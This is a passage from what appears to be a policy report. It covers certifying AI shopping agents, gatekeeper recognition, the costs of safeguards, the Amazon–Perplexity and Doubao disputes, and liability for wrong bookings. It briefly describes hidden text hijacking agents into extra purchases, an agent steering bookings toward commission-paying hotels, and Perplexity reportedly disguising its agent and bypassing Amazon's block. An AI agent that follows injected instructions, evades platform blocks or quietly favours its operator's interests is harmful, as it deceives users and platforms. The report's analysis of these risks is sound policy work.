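| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
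| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run very large open registries, and all three are on the white list. A registry can therefore accept foreign owners without having an especially bad record. Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but is only on the grey list, because its 31 inspections are too few to rule out bad luck. Gatekeepers that rank certifiers will need to make the same allowance for small certifiers.

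A flag's detention rate does not show how much the flag contributed to the detentions. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the ships they board are not a random sample. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, analysed 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean. In explaining detentions, the ship's age contributed 40% and the organisation that had certified it contributed 31%. The 31% suggests that the choice of certifier matters, though owners of bad ships may also seek out weak certifiers. Similarly, a certifier with many failing AI agents may be careless or simply have riskier customers.

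The lists give owners a reason to choose a good flag. Ships under a white-listed flag can qualify as low-risk if the flag has also had an international audit. Ports inspect low-risk ships every two or three years and high-risk ones about every six months. Lerner and Tirole's model depends on this kind of reward, which agent operators would lose if gatekeepers treated all certificates alike.

DeSombre argues in *Flagging Standards* that excluding substandard ships from some of the benefits of trade pushed open registries to raise their standards. Meanwhile, traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by opening second registries with easier terms. She calls the result a competition for the middle ground.

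But inspections haven't solved the problem. The detention rate has been around 4% for four years, higher than just before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU authorities found no single cause. They also report more false flags and forged certificates, and substandard ships that pass along the coast without entering a port. An agent that avoids strict gatekeepers would escape their checks in the same way.

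### Agreeing on a weak rule

Even if every certifier applies the shared rule properly, the gatekeepers may have agreed on a rule that is too weak. Suppose that three gatekeepers would tolerate serious errors in 0.5%, 1% and 3% of bookings, and that they settle on 3% to keep everyone in the agreement. If the strictest handles 10,000 of Wayfare's bookings a month, it would have to accept up to 300 spoiled trips a month instead of 50. At an assumed €50 each for refunds and complaints, the extra 250 trips a month would cost it €150,000 a year, so it would do better to stay out of the agreement.

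Consumer groups made this objection to trade agreements early on. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA's)* (2001), from a coalition of American and European groups, uses the hypothetical example of one country that requires cloth to withstand 200°C before catching fire and another that requires only 180°C. If the two treat their rules as equivalent, the less fire-resistant cloth gets into the stricter country by a "back door". TACD also warned that governments would hesitate to improve a rule if doing so might upset an agreement.

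The objection applies mainly to accepting foreign rules. Even TACD objected least to agreements that, like ordinary ones, covered only tests against the importing country's own standards. Governments also seem to have been cautious about accepting foreign rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues examined 99 trade agreements and found that nearly half promoted accepting the other side's test results. About a third promoted accepting its rules as equivalent, usually only as a best-efforts commitment.

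Companies can still shop for a lenient certifier under an ordinary agreement, because a foreign certifier can misapply a strict domestic rule. TACD predicted that companies would do this under the medical devices part of the 1998 EU-US agreement, but that part never came into full operation, so the prediction was never tested.

Governments have narrowed what they recognise under the Common Criteria, a security arrangement whose members accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. The certificates have seven levels, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. In 2014 members lowered the highest level they recognise from four to two, except for products that a laboratory had tested against jointly written requirements for that type of product, which could still be recognised up to level four.

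Under the old arrangement, a manufacturer could write its own list of security claims and choose the laboratory, so two firewalls at level four might have passed tests of different things. The members wanted more comparable results, and the change suited that aim. It doesn't prove that manufacturers had been seeking out lenient laboratories. A smaller group of European governments continued to recognise higher levels for products such as smart cards, where they had more experience of working together.

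Gatekeepers for agents could copy this division. They might all accept a basic test for hidden instructions from any listed certifier, but accept deeper tests only from certifiers that had followed a joint test plan.

A common rule can be strict, as the EU's product rules showed. Strict rules can also spread without agreement if a market is too valuable to leave and separate versions are expensive. After the EU required a common charging port on phones, Apple put the USB-C port on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. The law was probably a major cause, although Apple had already begun using the port on other devices. Other American states also adopted California's limits on car emissions, but they did so by passing laws, not because manufacturers chose to sell one model everywhere.

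A strict network's rule is more likely to spread among agents if operators can't easily switch the safeguard off elsewhere. A filter for hidden instructions that costs one cent per booking would add $500 a month to Wayfare's costs. If maintaining a second version without the filter cost $5,000 a month, the operator would use the filter everywhere. But a rule that Ana must confirm every payment could reduce the operator's sales. The operator could turn the confirmation off for other gatekeepers with a single setting, so that rule would probably not spread.

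### What safeguards cost

The estimates below use the earlier case in which recognition among six gatekeepers saves an operator $120,000 per agent. They assume 300 agents a year, 30% of them high-risk because they can spend large sums or make bookings that customers can't cancel. Without safeguards, an unsafe agent can try all three certifiers and gains access 25.5% of the time.

| Safeguard | Chance that an unsafe agent gets in | Average saving lost per agent |
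|---|---|---|
| Common minimum for certifiers, which removes the most lenient | 6.9% | $4,800 |
| Recognition for low-risk agents only | 2% at the strictest gatekeeper for high-risk agents; unchanged for others | $36,000 |
| Extra check of high-risk agents by each accepting gatekeeper | 7.7% for high-risk agents; unchanged for others | $12,000 |
| Disclosure of refusals, with any second test by the strictest certifier | 21.6% | $2,400 |
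| Spot tests of one accepted agent in 20 | Little immediate change | $6,000 |
| Suspension of one certifier every five years | Falls once the certifier is suspended | $1,600 |

A common minimum is the most cost-effective measure, provided that gatekeepers can check whether certifiers meet it. If a proficiency test includes only six faulty agents, even the lenient certifier, which passes 20% of faulty agents, has a 26% chance of catching them all. With 60 faulty agents, gatekeepers could remove any certifier that passed seven or more. They would then have about a 3% chance of wrongly removing a certifier that passes 5% of faulty agents, and about the same chance of wrongly keeping the lenient one. At $8,000 per test, testing three certifiers this way would cost $1.44 million a year, or $4,800 for each of the 300 agents.

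Real arrangements may cost more to run. TACD cited an estimate of more than $10 million for the American side to implement just one part of the EU-US agreement.

Limiting recognition to low-risk agents is simpler, but it gives up the whole $120,000 for three agents in ten. It also depends on defining low risk well. A limit of €300 per payment would not stop Wayfare from buying a €240 "protection package" for hundreds of customers, so gatekeepers should also cap a newly admitted agent's total daily spending.

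The extra check keeps more of the savings. If each of the five accepting gatekeepers spends $8,000 on every high-risk agent, the average cost is $12,000. The table assumes that the check catches 70% of the unsafe agents that certifiers missed. A check that repeated the certifiers' attacks might catch hardly any, so the gatekeeper should spend the money on attacks the certifiers did not try.

For disclosure, the table assumes that one applicant in ten fails its first test and pays $24,000 for another. The register of refusals should record which version failed and why. Gatekeepers could then tell an operator that fixed the fault from one that took the same agent to another certifier. A new fingerprint alone wouldn't show that the fault was fixed, because changing a single word also changes the fingerprint.

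Random spot tests find unsafe agents slowly. If the lenient certifier passed every safe agent, about 1% of the agents it approved would be unsafe. A gatekeeper that retested 15 of them a year would find an unsafe one about every six years, even with a perfect test. Comparing the certifier's scores with the gatekeeper's own, as in the back-checks described earlier, would reveal leniency sooner. Gatekeepers could also target their tests, as ports do. If 30 agents with earlier refusals or doubtful certifiers included two of the three unsafe ones, testing 15 of those 30 each year would find one a year on average.

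Suspending a lenient certifier costs little only while the certifier is small. The table assumes that it issued a third of the certificates and that its customers need new tests at $24,000 each. If operators shopping for an easier certificate had given it 80% of the market, a suspension would require 240 new tests costing $5.76 million, and some operators would have to wait months for an appointment. Gatekeepers should therefore investigate a certifier when its share suddenly grows, before it becomes too large to suspend.

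Using all of these safeguards except the restriction to low-risk agents would cost $26,800 per agent and leave $93,200 of the saving. An unsafe high-risk agent would get in about 2.1% of the time, almost as rarely as when the strictest gatekeeper accepted only its own certifier. An unsafe low-risk agent would get in 6.9% of the time. If running the arrangement costs $3 million a year, as assumed earlier, it would need 46 agents to break even instead of 25.

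None of these safeguards protects against a weak common rule. To guard against one, each gatekeeper needs to apply its own pass mark to the certifier's score, as suggested earlier. This adds almost nothing to the cost of testing, but an operator could pay for one test and have only four of the six gatekeepers accept the result.

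## Settling refusals, losses and disputes

A marketplace that accepts Wayfare's certificate can still refuse the agent for commercial reasons, for instance because Wayfare competes with the marketplace's own assistant or doesn't view the site's advertisements. Recognising a certificate doesn't oblige a private company to deal with the agent's operator.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. In an October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the agent that August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block. Amazon also objected that hidden instructions could hijack Comet, that Perplexity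 claimed broad rights to collect passwords, and that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery.

Perplexity's lawyers gave a different explanation, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. They argued that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising and can't be persuaded to buy more.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, relying on an earlier case that Facebook won, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

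The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet's assistant shops. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon, because the assistant is a tool and not a person. Wayfare runs on its operator's computers and contacts hotels directly, so its operator could not count on the same result.

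The ruling doesn't give agents a right of access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

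Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray report that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won an appeal on the hacking law. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon seems to be taking that route. It asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by data from its own servers. As of early December 2026, the district court does not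 appear to have ruled on the new complaint.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. An outside certifier could establish which company is right. In Perplexity's case, a certifier could have tested whether hidden text hijacks Comet, and a signed request would have shown Amazon which agent was visiting.

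But identifying Comet would also have made it easier to block, so Perplexity had a reason not to identify it. Operators will be more willing to identify their agents if doing so makes the agents more likely to be given access. No test could settle whether Amazon may insist that customers see its own recommendations and advertisements.

### Chinese apps and ByteDance's phone agent

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone with a built-in agent called Doubao, which reads the screen and taps it as a user would. WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, logged some users out when Doubao tried to operate it. Two large banks told customers to disable the agent before using their apps, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay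 also restricted the agent.

*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes real security problems. Banks couldn't distinguish the agent's taps from the customer's, and one user found a bank balance visible on other devices logged into Doubao. Sacks also reports the view that the apps were protecting their traffic and data, and finds no consensus in China on which motive matters more. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

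ByteDance's next version, released in September 2026, came with a protocol that lets each app allow or refuse automated taps. According to *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, for the first 30 days the agent would stay out of any outside app that had not opted in. After that, ByteDance would treat silence as permission, depending on how risky the app was, but would always respect a refusal. By the end of the 30 days, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

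Certification could help with the banks' objection, because a certifier could check what data leaves the phone and whether the agent marks its own taps so that a bank can recognise them. Certification would probably make little difference to DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps on the list that compete with Doubao, or to a listed game whose owner may not want automated players. ByteDance's protocol made it clear who decides, but an app can refuse with a simple declaration, so outsiders can't tell whether its concern is security or commercial.

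### When a refusal raises competition concerns

A small hotel can refuse Wayfare for almost any reason. The law is stricter for a dominant company, though less so in the United States, where even a monopolist may usually choose whom it deals with. The main exception is narrow and covers cases such as ending a profitable arrangement to harm a rival.

EU law goes further. Google refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies' apps to use, refusing an app access can be an abuse of dominance, even if the app would be viable without it. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible.

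If a dominant marketplace opened a channel for outside agents and then excluded Wayfare, the operator could make a similar argument. The marketplace would find it harder to justify the exclusion on security grounds if it already recognised Wayfare's certificate. Unfortunately, platforms have a reason to refuse every outside agent, because a marketplace that had never admitted any would be in a stronger legal position. The older EU cases require a company to share what it built for itself only if rivals can't do without it.

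In 2007 the European Commission fined Visa €10.2 million for keeping the bank Morgan Stanley out of its European network for more than six years. Visa had refused to admit the bank because it owned Discover, which Visa regarded as a competitor. Using an admission rule to keep out a qualified rival can therefore lead to a fine.

Competitors who set joint rules could also write the criteria to suit themselves. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that a fire-safety association would accept a proposal to approve plastic pipes. They paid for new members to join the association and attend its meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel companies could not escape antitrust liability by pointing to the association's rules. Card networks that agree on criteria for agents should therefore let operators and outside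 experts take part, publish the criteria with the evidence for them, and decide on each applicant separately. An agreement among the networks to refuse the same operator would be much harder to defend.

A flat fee can unintentionally exclude small operators because it takes a much larger share of their revenue. A fee proportional to an agent's bookings would be fairer, though larger operators would then subsidise the smaller ones' tests.

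Competition authorities have said little about admitting agents to platforms. In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the two American competition agencies jointly endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice in AI markets, but set no rules for agents. The Commission's closest case concerns chatbots. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta's policy of excluding rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and two months later it said it intended to order interim measures. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Google's own assistant uses.

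Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance on consumer law, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, even if another company supplied the agent. The American agencies do not appear to have said when a platform may refuse an AI agent. The Ninth Circuit judges came closer to addressing this, writing that a ban on Comet "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

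### The gatekeepers' reply

Gatekeepers answer that they have to deal with the damage agents cause. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). If Wayfare books the wrong room, Ana may well complain to the marketplace, whose staff then have to sort it out. A bank that can't tell an agent from a thief has to investigate both. Amazon also told reporters that food delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same.

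These are good reasons for letting a gatekeeper block a dangerous agent immediately and for requiring every agent to identify itself. They are weaker reasons for permanently banning an agent that has passed the relevant tests, especially if the gatekeeper runs a similar agent with similar faults. Asking the gatekeeper what the operator would have to fix to get in is one way to check whether a safety reason is genuine. If no fix would be enough, the reason is commercial. That may be lawful, but the operator should know it before paying for another test.

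### Who pays for the wrong Vienna

Suppose Wayfare gains access to every system and then books Ana a flight to Washington and a hotel in Vienna, Virginia. She has paid €860 with an EU bank card, and neither booking is refundable. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

Ana might ask her bank for a refund. Under the EU's current payment law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But Ana signed a mandate and both payments were within its limits, so the bank will probably treat them as authorised. She could also ask for a chargeback, in which her bank takes the money back from the seller under the card network's rules, but that claim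 looks weak too because the airline and the hotel supplied exactly what Wayfare ordered.

Ana's best claim is against Wayfare's operator. Under the EU's Package Travel Directive, a trader that agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during the booking, unless the traveller or unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances caused them. A flight and a hotel sold together for one trip usually count as a package. The operator might object that Ana agreed to pay before Wayfare had chosen anything, whereas the law was written for people who choose first. Even if that objection succeeded, she could still sue for breach of contract, with her signed request for Vienna, Austria, as evidence. The operator should end up owing her €860.

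The operator would struggle to recover the money from anyone else. Its model supplier has probably limited its own liability by contract. The certifier truthfully reported 300 bookings without a serious error, and the PIP case showed how hard it can be to recover money from a certifier even after a fraud. The card network that accepted the certificate promised Ana nothing about hotels.

With an American debit card, she might have more trouble recovering money from her bank. Under a federal rule called Regulation E, a customer who lets another person use her card is liable for that person's purchases, even ones she didn't authorise, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. It is unclear whether this rule applies when the user is software. If a court treated Wayfare as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet under the hacking law, the bank could argue that Ana made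 the purchase herself.

### The lesson of chip cards

Card networks have previously changed who pays for fraud to get banks and shops to adopt chip cards. In the United States, the customer's bank used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. From October 2015, if a criminal copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy in a shop without a chip reader, the loss moved to the shop's bank, which normally passed it on to the shop. The customer's bank still paid if it had not issued a chip card or if the shop had a chip reader.

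The rule gave each side a reason to upgrade without forcing either to. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip readers fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Some of the fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help.

The change also led to a competition dispute. Some small shops had bought chip readers in time but paid for counterfeit purchases while they waited for someone to certify the readers. In 2016 a group of them sued four card networks, alleging that the networks had agreed to shift liability on the same day and in the same way. Visa and Mastercard denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2025 to pay about $200 million to settle. Gatekeepers for agents should not move losses onto anyone who has applied for a certificate and is still waiting for a decision.

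The same principle would work for checks that a company either did or didn't do. A hotel that ignored a signed limit would pay for the excess, and a network that kept accepting a revoked certificate would pay for purchases made after it should have known of the revocation. The principle works less well for behaviour, because no equipment reliably stops an agent from choosing the wrong Vienna. The operator should pay for such mistakes, since it chose the model and can improve it.

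| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss now | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used Ana's card details without her consent | Her bank, or the merchant if it skipped a required check | The same |
| Wayfare misread a clear request | Operator if Ana pursues it, otherwise Ana | Operator |
| Ana's own instruction was wrong | Ana | Ana |
| Hidden text made Wayfare buy an extra | Ana, unless she wins a chargeback or a claim against the operator | Merchant if it planted the text, otherwise operator |
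| Certifier reported tests it had not run | Operator, after refunding customers | Certifier, up to an agreed cap |
| Network accepted a revoked certificate | Ana or the operator | Network, for purchases after the deadline for checking |

Making operators pay would also discourage them from releasing bad agents. If the average wrong booking costs €600 to refund (an assumed figure), an error rate of 0.1% costs the operator €0.60 per booking. At 1% it costs €6, more than the $5 the operator was assumed to earn. But this works only for errors that customers notice. If Ana's agent passed over a hotel that paid no commission and booked a slightly worse one that did, she would never claim.

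### Clauses for an arrangement

Gatekeepers could put the following rules in their recognition agreement and in their contracts with operators and certifiers. The periods and amounts are suggestions.

1. *Reasons.* A gatekeeper that refuses or removes a certified agent shall state in writing whether the reason is the certificate, the agent's conduct or the gatekeeper's own business interests. If it disputes something the certificate covers, it shall provide its evidence and say what the operator must correct. It shall not present a business reason as a safety reason.
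2. *Time limits.* The gatekeeper shall list any missing documents within ten days and decide within 30 days of receiving a complete file. If it misses the deadline, it shall refund its fee and the operator may appeal. Silence does not admit the agent.
3. *Emergency suspension.* A gatekeeper may block an agent at once if it has evidence of serious harm. It shall notify the operator and the certifier within 24 hours and give written reasons within three days. The suspension shall end after 14 days unless a retest or the appeal panel confirms the danger. Gatekeepers may share warnings, but each shall decide for itself whether to block the agent.
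4. *Appeal.* Three people who work for no gatekeeper, operator or certifier in the arrangement shall decide within 30 days whether the stated reason is true and whether the gatekeeper applied its rules equally. They may order a new decision, or lift a suspension that lacks evidence. They may not order a gatekeeper to admit an agent it has refused for an honestly stated business reason. The operator's fee shall not exceed $2,000, and the panel shall return it if the appeal succeeds.
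5. *Loss sharing.* The operator shall refund a customer within ten days if the agent departed from the customer's signed request. If it fails to pay, the gatekeeper that admitted the agent shall pay from the operator's deposit. The operator or gatekeeper may then recover the money from whoever skipped a required check. A certifier shall pay only if it failed to carry out its tests properly, and no more than ten times its fee unless it acted dishonestly.

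The third clause differs from the 1998 EU–US agreement, under which a suspension could last until both sides agreed on the laboratory's future. An agent's operator could go out of business while waiting, so the gatekeeper should have to justify a longer block. The fourth clause can't take away rights under competition law, so an operator that suspects an abuse of dominance could still go to court or a competition authority.

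The deposit should be proportional to the number of bookings so that it doesn't become another barrier for small operators. At an error rate of 0.1%, three months of refunds would come to €90,000 for Wayfare, which handles 50,000 bookings a month, and €1,800 for an operator that handles 1,000. A gatekeeper could ask for more if an agent's error rate proved higher.
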